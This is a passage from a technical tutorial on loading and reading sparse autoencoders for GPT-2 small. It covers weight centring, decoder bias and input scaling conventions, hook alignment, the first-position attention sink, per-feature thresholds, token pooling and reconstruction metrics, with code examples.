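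The predictions survive because every part of GPT-2 that reads the stream does so through a LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}} + b$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the entries, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $g$ and $b$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. LayerNorm starts by subtracting the mean, so it gives the same output for $x$ and for $x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}$. With centred embeddings, the attention layer of block 0 therefore receives the same normalised input and computes the same output, except that its centred output weights remove the output's mean. The sum of two centred vectors is centred, so the same argument applies to the MLP and to each later block. At every hook point in the stream, the processed model therefore has the raw model's vector minus its mean, apart from rounding.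 The final LayerNorm removes the mean before the output matrix, so centring the stream does not change that matrix's input.

The other options preserve the predictions for different reasons. Folding the LayerNorm parameters only moves a multiplication and an addition into the next operation. Moving the value biases has no effect on the predictions because each head's attention weights add up to 1, so the bias contributes the same vector wherever the head attends. Centring the output matrix shifts all 50,257 scores at a position by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. The raw scores still differ between the two ways of loading, so a comparison should use probabilities or the CE loss.

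An SAE has no LayerNorm in front of it, so its encoder takes dot products with the vector as it is. Removing the mean therefore changes the dot product for feature $i$ by $-\bar{x}$ times the sum of that feature's 768 encoder weights. This will raise some features and lower others. The mean can also be a large part of the vector. A mean of 0.1 contributes a component of length 0.1 × √768, about 2.8, and failing to reconstruct it adds 7.7 to the squared error.

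### Whether Bloom's SAEs need centred activations

SAELens' *Usage Guide* recommends `from_pretrained_no_processing` because most SAEs were trained on raw activations and the default processing may break them. This is good general advice, but Bloom's SAEs are probably an exception.

Bloom trained them in early 2024 with code built on TransformerLens, where a plain `from_pretrained` centres the stream. His account of the training has no mention of weight processing or of turning it off. The guide from Nous Research also pairs the block 8 SAE with a plain `from_pretrained`. This last point is weak evidence, since a wrong pairing would run just as smoothly. On balance, the call to use for Bloom's set is:

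```python
from sae_lens import HookedSAETransformer

model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small", device=device)
```

It is possible to check this without relying on anyone's documentation. If the loaded configuration includes `model_from_pretrained_kwargs`, the field for model-loading options, a value of `True` for `center_writing_weights` there confirms it:

```python
print(meta.model_from_pretrained_kwargs)
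```

The weights contain better evidence. Each decoder bias started at the geometric median of the activations, and training seems to have moved it little. Bloom found that the final bias of some SAEs was fairly close to the geometric median of about 250,000 sampled activations. A geometric median is a weighted average of its points, so if every training vector had a mean of zero, the median does too, and the mean of the decoder bias should have stayed near zero.

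```python
raw = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gpt2-small", device=device)
tokens = raw.to_tokens(text)                 # text: a paragraph of ordinary prose

_, cache = raw.run_with_cache(tokens)
x = cache[meta.hook_name][:, 1:]             # leave out the BOS position

print(x.mean().item(), sae.b_dec.mean().item())
```

If the raw activations have a mean clearly different from zero and the bias does not, the autoencoder was trained on centred vectors. If both means are non-zero and similar, it was probably trained on raw vectors. If both are close to zero, the test is inconclusive, but one can encode the text with centred and with raw vectors and see which result is closer to Bloom's published figures for block 8, about 65 active features per token and 92.6% of variance explained.

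Both versions are available from the raw model, because one line reproduces the effect of the processing:

```python
x_centred = x - x.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
```

The original vector cannot be recovered from the centred one, because the centred vector no longer contains the mean. Someone using several sets of SAEs can therefore load GPT-2 small once without processing and centre the vectors only for the sets that need it. This also works with TransformerBridge, which leaves the weights unprocessed. But for GPT-2, SAELens recommends the older `HookedSAETransformer` because its support is more mature.

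### A centred vector in the toy SAE

The toy SAE from the introduction shows what the wrong processing can do. Suppose it learned from raw vectors, and the user's model delivers centred ones. The encoder then receives (1, −1) where it should have received (3, 1). Subtracting $b_{dec}$ = (2, 0) leaves (−1, −1):

| Feature | Dot product with (−1, −1) | After the bias | Activation | Correct activation |
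|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two features that should be active are off, and the one that should be off is on. The reconstruction is (2, 0) + 0.9 × (−0.8, −0.6) = (1.28, −0.54). Its squared error against the input, (1, −1), is 0.29, lower than the 0.5 of the correct run. A user who looked only at the reconstruction error would conclude that the SAE was working better than before.

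The toy example exaggerates the danger, because centring removes one of its two dimensions but only one of 768 in GPT-2 small. In the real model, the wrong processing will change some features more than others and will usually make the reconstruction worse. Still, the toy result is a reason to confirm the processing directly rather than infer it from a low error.

### The decoder bias

Bloom calls the decoder bias in his SAEs "tied" because the encoder and decoder share it. Other SAEs add a bias in the decoder but don't subtract it from the encoder's input. Apollo Research's SAE for block 6 is one of these, and its configuration sets `apply_b_dec_to_input` to false.

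`sae.encode` follows the configuration, so the risk is mainly in custom code that implements the encoder from the weights. If that code doesn't subtract the decoder bias in the toy SAE, the input (3, 1) gives dot products of 3, 1 and −3. After adding the encoder bias of −0.5, A has an activation of 2.5, B has 0.5 and C is off. The decoder returns (2, 0) + (2.5, 0) + (0, 0.5) = (4.5, 0.5), and the squared error rises from 0.5 to 2.5. L0 would not reveal the error because the same two features are active as in the correct run.

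If the same code also forgets to add $b_{dec}$ in the decoder, the output is (2.5, 0.5), exactly the correct reconstruction, even though A's activation is five times too large. The cancellation is so exact only because the toy's bias lies along A's direction. Still, it means that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that handwritten encoder code is right. Comparing the feature activations with the library's does:

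```python
f_own = torch.relu((x - sae.b_dec) @ sae.W_enc + sae.b_enc)
print((f_own - sae.encode(x)).abs().max())
```

The largest difference should be close to zero for Bloom's SAEs, whichever version of $x$ goes in.

The two conventions are equally expressive, because $W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}$ equals $W_{enc}x + (b_{enc} - W_{enc}b_{dec})$. Any SAE that subtracts the decoder bias can be rewritten as one that doesn't, with a different encoder bias. In the toy example, the new encoder biases would be −2.5, −0.5 and 1.1. A user can't switch the setting and keep the old encoder bias.

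### Input scaling

OpenAI's SAEs need one more step. For each vector, OpenAI's released code subtracts the mean of the entries, $\mu$, and divides by their standard deviation, $s$:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{s}, \qquad s = \frac{\|x - \mu\mathbf{1}\|}{\sqrt{n - 1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries, 768 in GPT-2 small, so every scaled vector has a length of about 27.7. In their paper, Gao and colleagues instead describe the scaling as setting the length to 1.

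The SAE encodes $\tilde{x}$ and decodes to a reconstruction of it, $\hat{\tilde{x}}$. To get back to a vector that GPT-2 small can use, the code multiplies by $s$ and adds the mean:

$$\hat{x} = s\,\hat{\tilde{x}} + \mu\mathbf{1}$$

For the vector (3, 1), $\mu$ is 2 and $s$ is √2, so the SAE receives (0.71, −0.71). If it returned (0.6, −0.6), the reconstruction would be about (2.85, 1.15). The squared error is 0.023 in the scaled units and 0.046 in the original ones, because squared error scales with $s^2$, which is 2 here. Errors measured before undoing the scaling therefore can't be compared with errors measured in the residual stream.

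The scaling for OpenAI's SAEs removes the mean, so they give the same feature activations whether or not TransformerLens has centred the weights. That processing does matter for Bloom's set. Ge and colleagues only rescale the length, which doesn't remove the mean.

It also changes what the size of an activation means. Doubling the residual stream vector leaves $\tilde{x}$ the same, so the feature activations don't depend on the vector's length. They are also on a different scale from those in Bloom's set. Code that follows the paper's description and divides by the length makes the SAE's input about 27.7 times too short. The encoder bias doesn't fit an input that short, so it is best to let SAELens apply the scaling stored with the SAE.

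Undoing the scaling requires the $\mu$ and $s$ of the same vectors. If the code keeps only the latest values and encodes prompt A and then prompt B, decoding A's features will use B's values. Encoding and decoding each batch before moving to the next avoids this.

SAEs that users train themselves may use a simpler scaling called `expected_average_only_in`. In the SAELens source code, this multiplies every vector by the same factor, √768 divided by the average length of the activations, so longer vectors stay longer than shorter ones. Dividing by that factor undoes the scaling.

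### Attaching the SAE at the right hook

The easiest way to avoid a wrong hook point is never to type it. The code above reads `meta.hook_name` from the SAE's configuration, so changing the `sae_id` changes the hook as well. `HookedSAETransformer` can also attach the SAE itself:

```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])
f = cache[meta.hook_name + ".hook_sae_acts_post"]
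```

This call replaces the original vector with the SAE's reconstruction in the forward pass, which changes everything the model computes after that point. If there is a second SAE at block 10, its input is affected by the reconstruction error from block 8. Setting `sae.use_error_term = True` adds the difference between the original vector and the reconstruction back, so the later blocks receive the original vector.

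`run_with_cache_with_saes` removes the SAE when it finishes, but `model.add_sae(sae)` leaves it attached until someone calls `model.reset_saes()`. In a notebook, it is easy to forget that an SAE is still attached and mistake later measurements for those of the unmodified model.

### Loading without TransformerLens

SAELens' SAEs are ordinary PyTorch modules, and they also work with activations from Hugging Face's own GPT-2:

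```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, GPT2Model

hf = GPT2Model.from_pretrained("gpt2").to(device).eval()
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
ids = tok(tok.bos_token + text, return_tensors="pt").input_ids.to(device)

with torch.no_grad():
    states = hf(ids, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states

x = states[8]                              # input to block 8
x = x - x.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)       # for SAEs trained on centred vectors
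f = sae.encode(x)
```

Hugging Face does not process the weights, so the code has to centre the vector for any SAE that expects it. The list `states` has 13 entries:

| Entry | Same vector in TransformerLens, before any centring | SAE in Bloom's main set | SAE in OpenAI's sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | block 0 | none |
| 1 | `blocks.1.hook_resid_pre` or `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | block 1 | block 0 |
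| 8 | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` or `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` | block 8 | block 7 |
| 11 | `blocks.11.hook_resid_pre` or `blocks.10.hook_resid_post` | block 11 | block 10 |
| 12 | none of the residual stream hooks | none | none |

For Bloom's SAEs, the index into `hidden_states` is the block number, and for OpenAI's it is one higher. Hugging Face's code applies the final LayerNorm, including its learned scale and shift, to the output of block 11 before storing it as the last entry. That entry is the wrong input for OpenAI's SAE for block 11 and for the extra SAE that Neuronpedia calls `12-res-jb`, because both need the unnormalised output. A PyTorch forward hook on `hf.h[11]` can record it.

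Block numbering also matters with forward hooks. The example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* records the output of `layers[12]` in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, because its SAE reads the output of block 12. Someone who adapts the example to Bloom's block 8 SAE by writing `hf.h[8]` will get the output of block 8, but the SAE needs that block's input. To get the input, one can record the output of `hf.h[7]` or use a forward pre-hook on `hf.h[8]`, which records what goes into the block. The example for NNsight, another library for reading activations, also takes the layer's output and needs the same adjustment.

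An error of one block is hard to notice because neighbouring vectors in the stream are alike. The input to block 9 is the input to block 8 plus two additions, so many of the same features will fire on it. A direct comparison with TransformerLens on the same tokens finds the error at once:

```python
_, cache = raw.run_with_cache(ids, prepend_bos=False)
print((states[8] - cache["blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"]).abs().max())
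```

The comparison must use the model without processing, because centring would introduce a difference. Any remaining difference should be rounding error, tiny relative to the vectors.

### Mismatches and how to find them

In the table, `x` is the vector passed to the SAE and `meta` is `sae.cfg.metadata`.

| Mismatch | Symptom | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Model of another width | shape error | compare the last dimension of `x` with `sae.cfg.d_in` |
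| Another model of the same width | no error message; poor reconstruction; features that don't fit the text | compare the name in the model's loading call with `meta.model_name` |
| Wrong kind of hook, such as an MLP output | no error message; L0 far from the published value | compare `x` with `cache[meta.hook_name]` on the same tokens |
| Layer off by one | plausible features; somewhat worse reconstruction | encode the stream one block earlier and one later; the error relative to the vector's size should normally be lowest at the SAE's own hook |
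| Final LayerNorm included | poor reconstruction at the last layer only | compare `x` with the output of `hf.h[11]` |
| Wrong weight processing | some features missing and others active without reason; the error may rise or fall | print `x.mean(dim=-1)`, which is zero for centred vectors, and compare with the mean of `sae.b_dec` |
| Input scaling left out | with TopK, a normal L0 but activations that are too large | for OpenAI's SAEs, check that the full encoding step gives the same features for `x` and `2 * x` |
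| Scaling not undone | for OpenAI's SAEs, reconstructions with a length near 27.7 at every token, whatever the length of the original | compare the lengths of `x` and the reconstruction |
| Decoder bias not subtracted | shifted activations, sometimes with a normal L0 | compare handwritten activations with `sae.encode(x)` |
| Old code on version 6 | deprecation warning, or an attribute error for `cfg.hook_name` | run `pip show sae-lens`; look for the setting in `meta` |
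| New code on version 5 | attribute error, because `sae` is a tuple | print `type(sae)` |
| SAE still attached from an earlier run | the model's normal CE loss is too high | call `model.reset_saes()` and measure again |

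## Reading feature activations and setting a threshold

Once the SAE and the model are loaded, getting a prompt's features means tokenising the text, running the model, taking the vectors at the SAE's hook point, and then encoding them.

```python
text = "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the keys to"

with torch.no_grad():
    tokens = model.to_tokens(text)             # puts a BOS token first
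    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
    x = cache[meta.hook_name]                  # 1 × 15 × 768
    f = sae.encode(x)                          # 1 × 15 × 24,576
```

The dimensions of `f` are texts, tokens and features. TransformerLens puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the prompt's 14 tokens. For GPT-2, this is the end-of-text token. Positions start at 0, so `f[0, 13, 17491]` is the activation of feature 17,491 at " keys". `model.to_str_tokens(text)` prints the tokens in order.

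Three quick checks catch many mistakes:

```python
print(f.shape)                                          # torch.Size([1, 15, 24576])
print(f.min().item())                                   # 0.0
print((f[:, 1:] > 0).sum(dim=-1).float().mean().item()) # about 65 on ordinary prose
```

A ReLU can't output a negative number, so a negative minimum means the code is reading something else, such as the encoder's output before the ReLU. The third line measures L0, but one short prompt is too little text to compare with Bloom's figure of 65. Bloom mentions in the discussion under *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that the number of active features sometimes grows over the course of a prompt, so 15 tokens may well give a lower count. A few thousand tokens of prose, split into pieces of 128 tokens, would be a fairer test.

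### The strongest features at a token

```python
pos = 13                                       # " keys"
values, ids = f[0, pos].topk(10)

for i, v in zip(ids.tolist(), values.tolist()):
    print(f"{v:7.2f}   gpt2-small/8-res-jb/{i}")
```

The second column is the path of the feature's Neuronpedia page, made up of the model, the SAE and the feature number. Feature 17,491 should be high on the list, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that it fires strongly on prompts of this kind that contain "the keys". If it is missing, something earlier in the code is probably wrong.

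Neuronpedia's website offers the same search and by default ranks features by their highest activation anywhere in the text. A user can also select some of the tokens and rank features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. Neuronpedia gives an example that searches Bloom's set with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Selecting the two words of the title brings a feature for "Great" to the top.

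*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a newer search that lists the top features for each token. Its results can differ from those of the code above even when both are correct, because the search hides features that fire on a large share of tokens. On Neuronpedia's page for block 0, the limit is 0.75% of tokens. The same limit at block 8 would hide, for example, feature 20,211, which responds to code and technical terms and fires on 1.743% of tokens.

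### The first position

Almost every average or ranking of features should leave out position 0, as the third check above does, because GPT-2's residual stream vector is far larger there than at other positions. Printing `x[0].norm(dim=-1)` shows this at any block after the first.

Later attention heads in GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model, attend heavily to the first position whatever the text contains. This is called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the cause to the MLP in the first block, which turns the model's learned vector for the first position into very large values on a few of the 768 coordinates. The later heads have learned biases that favour those coordinates.

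One experiment used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code, and measured the attention from the second half of each text to the first position. This attention averaged 56.3%. Replacing the first position vector with the second reduced it to 1.7%, while zeroing the embedding of the token at the first position left it at 56.1%. The large activation therefore comes from the position, not from the BOS token.

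This is the reason to add a BOS token even if a text doesn't seem to need one. Otherwise the first word of the prompt takes position 0, where the position signal overwhelms whatever information the stream holds about that word. The BOS token takes that position instead, and nobody needs to interpret it. It attends only to itself, so its vector is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the text. The model still needs the BOS token as input, so the slice `[:, 1:]`, which drops it, belongs after the forward pass.

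It is less clear whether Bloom's training texts began with a BOS token, because he doesn't mention it in his description of the training. `meta.prepend_bos` holds the recorded setting, but that value may be a default added by conversion software, as probably happened with the Apollo Research file. This matters little for later tokens, since the sink forms at the first position either way. A reader can check this by encoding the same paragraph with and without the BOS token, using `prepend_bos=False` for the second run, and comparing the features from the second word on. The positions shift by one between the two runs.

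`to_tokens` adds a BOS token automatically, unlike Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokeniser. If the text already starts with the end-of-text token, which GPT-2 uses as its BOS token, the output starts with two of them.

Including position 0 can distort both the average number of active features and feature rankings. Suppose 500 features fire there and 65 at every other position. Over 128 tokens, the first position raises the average count by about 3, which is easy to miss. Over a 15-token prompt, it raises it by 29. The effect on rankings is greater, because a single huge activation can outweigh everything else in the text. Lin gives this reason for Neuronpedia's option to hide the BOS token, and one of the SAELens examples also skips position 0 when it counts active features.

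The large activations can also affect which features an SAE learns. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that 97% of the variance of GPT-2's residual stream at the middle block lies along a single direction. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several random seeds and ranked each SAE's features by how much the model's loss rose when they set the feature to zero. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run. When the SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of TopK, all 50 had a counterpart.

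Their explanation is that many combinations of features can add up to the one dominant direction, and TopK doesn't favour any of them. An L1 penalty discourages roundabout combinations because they need larger activations. This suggests that the effect is weaker in Bloom's set, and it is a reason for caution with rankings from TopK SAEs. That caution may apply less to OpenAI's SAEs, because Delisle and Tan found that normalising the input substantially reduces the effect in some published SAEs.

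Dropping the first position doesn't solve the problem in every model. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Work by Ran-Milo and colleagues suggests that GPT-2 should behave more like Llama, and a principal component analysis of `x[:, 1:]` over a few thousand tokens would show whether it does at a given layer.

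### What zero means

In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active when its activation is above zero. The encoder outputs exactly zero for all other features, so a small tolerance is unnecessary. The published L0 values use this definition.

Other activation functions give zero a different meaning. With TopK, whether a feature gets a zero depends on its competitors at that token, and with JumpReLU on its own threshold. The table applies the three functions to four features at two tokens, with *k* = 2 and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 for every feature:

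| Before the activation function | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 2.0, 0.3, −1.0 | 5.0, 2.0, 0.3, 0 | 5.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 5.0, 2.0, 0, 0 |
| 5.0, −0.4, 0.3, −1.0 | 5.0, 0, 0.3, 0 | 5.0, 0, 0.3, 0 | 5.0, 0, 0, 0 |

The third feature has the same value, 0.3, at both tokens. TopK drops it at the first token and keeps it at the second only because the second feature no longer ranks above it. So a zero from OpenAI's SAEs doesn't show that the feature's direction was absent from the stream. JumpReLU can also set a weak match to zero, but it zeroes the same range of values at every token.

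Weak activations are therefore mainly a problem with ReLU SAEs, which don't filter them out, so users may be tempted to add a cutoff by hand.

### Why one cutoff for all features misleads

If the decoder directions have length 1, an activation of 10 adds a component of length 10 to the reconstruction. Activations of different features are therefore comparable as measures of how much each feature contributes to the reconstruction, but not as evidence that a concept is present, because one feature may reach 40 on a perfect example of its concept and another may never exceed 2.

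Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked features by how well they separated failed from successful prompts. They used Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's average activation on the two groups divided by its standard deviation, which cancels out the feature's scale. The top ten features had nearly equal values, from 2.66 to 2.93, but their average activations on the failed prompts ranged from 0.48 to 10.3. A cutoff of 2 on those averages would have kept only feature 17,491, even though the other nine separated the prompts about as well.

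Feature 17,491 came first in the original run but in none of the four runs that used new prompts generated with other random seeds. The top feature was 7,536 in two of those runs, 10,960 in another and 19,149 in the last. These three had average activations of 0.76, 0.69 and 1.13 in the original run, so the cutoff would have been a poor choice because it would have discarded all of them.

A fixed cutoff doesn't work equally well across layers either. Bloom's table lists L0 and the average sum of activations per token, and dividing the sum by L0 gives the average activation of an active feature. This is about 0.4 at block 0, 2.6 at block 8 and 4.6 at block 11, so a cutoff of 1 is strict at block 0 and lenient at block 11. These averages may include the first position, which would inflate them after block 0.

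### Cutoffs that respect the feature's scale

Two common methods set a feature's threshold from its own activations on a reference sample of text. The first sets the threshold at a fraction of the feature's maximum activation in the sample, such as half. Because the maximum is a single value, one outlier can determine it, and it tends to rise as the sample grows. If the sample includes position 0, the maximum may come from there, and then the feature will hardly ever reach the threshold at other positions.

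The other option is a quantile, such as the median, which is much less sensitive to outliers. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues set each feature's threshold at the 50th percentile of its activations, and kept features that were active on between 0.1% and 98% of tokens. Specifying which activations the quantile covers is important. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens has a median of zero over all tokens, so the rule has no effect. Taking the median over the non-zero activations avoids this, but then half of them pass by construction, even if the feature only fires on noise.

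Keeping only the *k* strongest features at each token requires no reference sample and produces a short list. However, it favours features whose activations are generally large, and it returns *k* features even at a token where none stands out.

The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose four features fire at one token, and a reference sample gives the maximum and the median of each feature's non-zero activations:

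| Feature | Activation at the token | Maximum | Median when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 40 | 8.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

Five reasonable rules give five different lists:

| Rule | Features kept |
|---|---|
| Above zero | A, B, C, D |
| Above 1 | A, B, C |
| Two strongest at the token | A, C |
| Above the feature's own median | B, C |
| At least half the feature's own maximum | B |

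Feature A has the strongest activation of the four and contributes most to the reconstruction, but its activation is weak relative to its own maximum. Its top examples on Neuronpedia have activations near 40 and may have little in common with this token. Feature B is at 80% of its maximum, so its top examples are a much better guide to why it is active here.

Reconstructing or editing the vector should use all non-zero features, because the SAE learned to decode the full set. A cutoff relative to each feature's own range works better for describing a text in words. Comparing two groups of prompts may need no cutoff, since a measure like Cohen's *d* uses the full range of activations.

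The following code applies the half-maximum rule, with `ref_batches` as a list of token tensors from ordinary text, each at most 128 tokens long and starting with BOS:

```python
peak = torch.zeros(sae.cfg.d_sae, device=device)
count = torch.zeros_like(peak)

with torch.no_grad():
    for batch in ref_batches:
        _, c = model.run_with_cache(batch)
        a = sae.encode(c[meta.hook_name])[:, 1:].flatten(0, 1)
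        peak = torch.maximum(peak, a.max(dim=0).values)
        count += (a > 0).sum(dim=0)

strong = (f[0, 1:] >= 0.5 * peak) & (f[0, 1:] > 0) & (count >= 20)
```

The loop keeps only a running maximum and a count because the full activations for 10,000 tokens and 24,576 features would take up nearly 1 GB of memory. The last condition removes features with fewer than 20 activations in the sample. Without it, any activation of a feature that never fired in the sample would count as strong, because that feature's maximum is zero. The number 20 is arbitrary, and a rare feature may need a larger sample to reach it.

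### Do weak activations matter?

In the discussion under Bloom's release, a reader remarked that the weakest features at a token usually make no sense for the text. The reader wondered whether these features are noise or whether the model needs them in ways nobody understands yet. This led to two small experiments, which are best treated as informal reports because neither came with published data or code.

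One researcher working with Neel Nanda on a circuit in a language model used an SAE with an L0 of 50, kept only the ten strongest features per prompt, and set the rest to zero. On their task, this worked better than an SAE with an L0 of 10, and the features seemed easier to interpret.

This is some evidence for cutting weak features, but it compares the truncated SAE with a different SAE, not with its own full set of 50 features, so it doesn't show that the other 40 were useless. The SAE with an L0 of 10 may also have lost because its ten features had distorted values, if both SAEs used an L1 penalty. It would have needed a stronger penalty to reach that L0, and a stronger penalty shrinks the surviving activations more.

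The second experiment suggests that weak features can matter. A participant rebuilt the residual stream from only the *k* strongest features and checked where an attention head in the next layer attended. The head originally attended to "Mary" and not to "John", and three features were enough to preserve this. When "Martha" replaced "John", it took more features to keep the head attending to "Mary". The strongest features may plausibly encode something broad, such as "a woman's name", while weaker ones separate "Mary" from "Martha". The participant didn't report how many more features it took, or whether other names had the same effect.

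The two results are compatible. A few strong features can be enough for a coarse distinction and too few for a fine one.

Later work has tested related questions, though not these exact comparisons. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) varied the activation threshold for the contexts used to interpret features. Higher thresholds left fewer features, but those that remained got better interpretation scores. This supports the reader's impression that weak activations are harder to explain, but doesn't show whether the model uses them. The paper also notes that a shared threshold may be unfair to one of the methods it compares, which is another instance of the problem of different scales.

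*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) gives a reason to be careful about truncating. It reports a test in which TopK SAEs trained with 128 active features per token were run with 64 and 32. As *k* fell, many more features became almost dead (firing less than once in 100,000 tokens) in these SAEs than in one trained to work at every *k* up to 128. Keeping only the top 32 can therefore remove features that rarely rank that high from the analysis, even if they carry specific information when they fire. This doesn't refute the result with the ten strongest features, because the test used TopK SAEs and was not a task like the ones above.

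On this evidence, weak activations are a poor basis for a story about what a text means, and it is still unsafe to assume that the model ignores them. For a particular task, the second experiment is easy to repeat. This function keeps the *k* strongest features at each token:

```python
def keep_top(f, k):
    values, ids = f.topk(k, dim=-1)
    return torch.zeros_like(f).scatter(-1, ids, values)
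```

To find how many features a behaviour needs, one can decode the result for increasing *k*, put it back into the model, and record the behaviour. It helps to include prompts with easily confused alternatives, since an easy contrast like Mary and John may make a small *k* look sufficient. Position 0 should keep its original vector in this test, because a poor reconstruction there could disturb the attention sink and affect every later token.

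### Pooling over tokens

Comparing whole texts usually requires one number per feature and text, not one per token. The usual choices are the maximum, the mean and the value at the last token:

```python
g = f[0, 1:]                       # leave out the first position

by_max  = g.max(dim=0).values
by_mean = g.mean(dim=0)
by_last = g[-1]
```

Moghadasi and Ghaderi took the mean over the last three tokens of each prompt, and list this choice among their limitations. Their figures show what it can hide. Feature 17,491 fired on 42 of the 61 failed prompts and had an average of 10.3 over all 61, so its average where it fired was about 15. In a prompt that ends in "the keys to", the feature can't respond to "keys" at " the", because GPT-2 has not read the word yet. At least two patterns would give the same average:

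| Pattern | " the" | " keys" | " to" | Mean of the three | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on the word only | 0 | 45 | 0 | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Stays on afterwards | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

In the first pattern, the feature only marks the word. In the second, the information is also present at the position where the model predicts the name. You can't tell the two patterns apart from the mean, and if you read only the last token in the first pattern, the feature would seem never to have fired.

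Averaging over all prompts also hides whether a feature fired more often or more strongly. The feature's average was 56 times higher on failed prompts than on successful ones, but nearly all of that difference came from how often it fired. It fired on only 3 of the 239 successful prompts, and its average activation on those was 14.5, close to the average of 15 on the failed prompts where it fired. Reporting the share of prompts with any activation alongside the average strength where the feature fired separates the two effects.

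With mean pooling, a single activation of 45 gives 3.2 in a text of 14 tokens but 0.45 in a text of 100. Max pooling gives 45 in both, but a longer text is more likely to contain a high value by chance. The maximum also doesn't show whether a feature fired once or throughout the text. Last-token pooling doesn't depend on length in these ways, but it measures what the model carries to the end of the text. If the text ends with a full stop, the features may mostly be about sentence endings.

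No method is consistently best in the studies that compare them. *Follow the Features* (2026) used SAE features to select training examples for instruction tuning. Using the last token gave slightly higher scores than using the mean, with 2.24% against 1.96% on the AlpacaEval benchmark and 31.50% against 31.46% on a set of leaderboard tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used the model's activations without an SAE, on texts about companies' environmental, social and governance conduct. The last token worked best on the environmental task and the maximum worked best on the other two, perhaps because only a few tokens in those texts carried a strong signal.

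Each token should go through the encoder before any pooling, because the SAE was trained on the vectors of single tokens. Suppose a feature's values before the ReLU are 4, −2 and −2 at three tokens. Encoding first gives activations of 4, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.33. Averaging the residual stream vectors first gives a value of 0 before the ReLU, so the feature's activation is also 0.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found a related effect in hallucination detection, using a small trained network instead of an SAE. Max pooling did worse than mean pooling on raw activations in nine of twelve settings, but better in all twelve when the network processed each token before pooling.

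A cutoff can also come before pooling. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps the *N* strongest features at each token and sums their activations over the whole text. This stops weak activations from accumulating, but the sum grows with the length of the text, so comparing texts of different lengths requires a correction, such as dividing by the number of tokens.

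The tokeniser pads the shorter texts in a batch. If the padding is on the right, `f[:, -1]` returns the features of a padding token for every text but the longest, and the mean and maximum also include padding. GPT-2's end-of-text token, which is also its BOS token, is often used for padding, so a mask that removes every copy of it would also remove the BOS token. It is safer to record each text's length before padding and pool only over positions 1 to the last real token.

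## Checking the reconstruction

The features at a token describe GPT-2's residual stream vector only as well as the decoder can rebuild that vector from them. Variance explained, L0 and the norm ratio measure this at the hook point. Spliced loss and loss recovered measure how the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the vector.

### Comparing the vectors

The code below reuses `ref_batches` from the half-maximum rule. The texts should all have the same length, so that no padding gets in.

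```python
hook_name = meta.hook_name
sae.use_error_term = False
xs, x_hats, counts = [], [], []

with torch.no_grad():
    for batch in ref_batches:
        _, cache = model.run_with_cache(batch, names_filter=hook_name)
        x = cache[hook_name][:, 1:].flatten(0, 1)    # leave out position 0
        f = sae.encode(x)
        xs.append(x.cpu())
        x_hats.append(sae.decode(f).cpu())
        counts.append((f > 0).sum(dim=-1).cpu())

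x, x_hat = torch.cat(xs), torch.cat(x_hats)

error    = (x - x_hat).pow(2).sum(dim=-1).mean()
variance = (x - x.mean(dim=0)).pow(2).sum(dim=-1).mean()

print("variance explained", (1 - error / variance).item())
print("L0", torch.cat(counts).float().mean().item())
print("norm ratio", (x_hat.norm(dim=-1) / x.norm(dim=-1)).mean().item())
```

Variance explained compares the SAE's squared error with that of a trivial substitute, the average vector $\bar{x}$ over all tokens $t$ in the sample:

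$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

An SAE that returned $\bar{x}$ at every token would score 0%, and a worse one would score below zero. (This $\bar{x}$ is an average over tokens, unlike the mean that weight processing removes.)

It is easy to forget to subtract $\bar{x}$, which always raises the score or leaves it the same. For example, if one coordinate has the values 9 and 11 and an SAE returns 10 both times, the SAE has learned only the average, and the formula gives it 0%. Without the subtraction, the denominator is 81 + 121 = 202 instead of 2, and the score is 99%.

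L0 has no correct value, because nobody knows how many concepts are present at a token. It should be read alongside variance explained, since using more features makes a good reconstruction easier. A user can check whether L0 matches the published figure for the same SAE.

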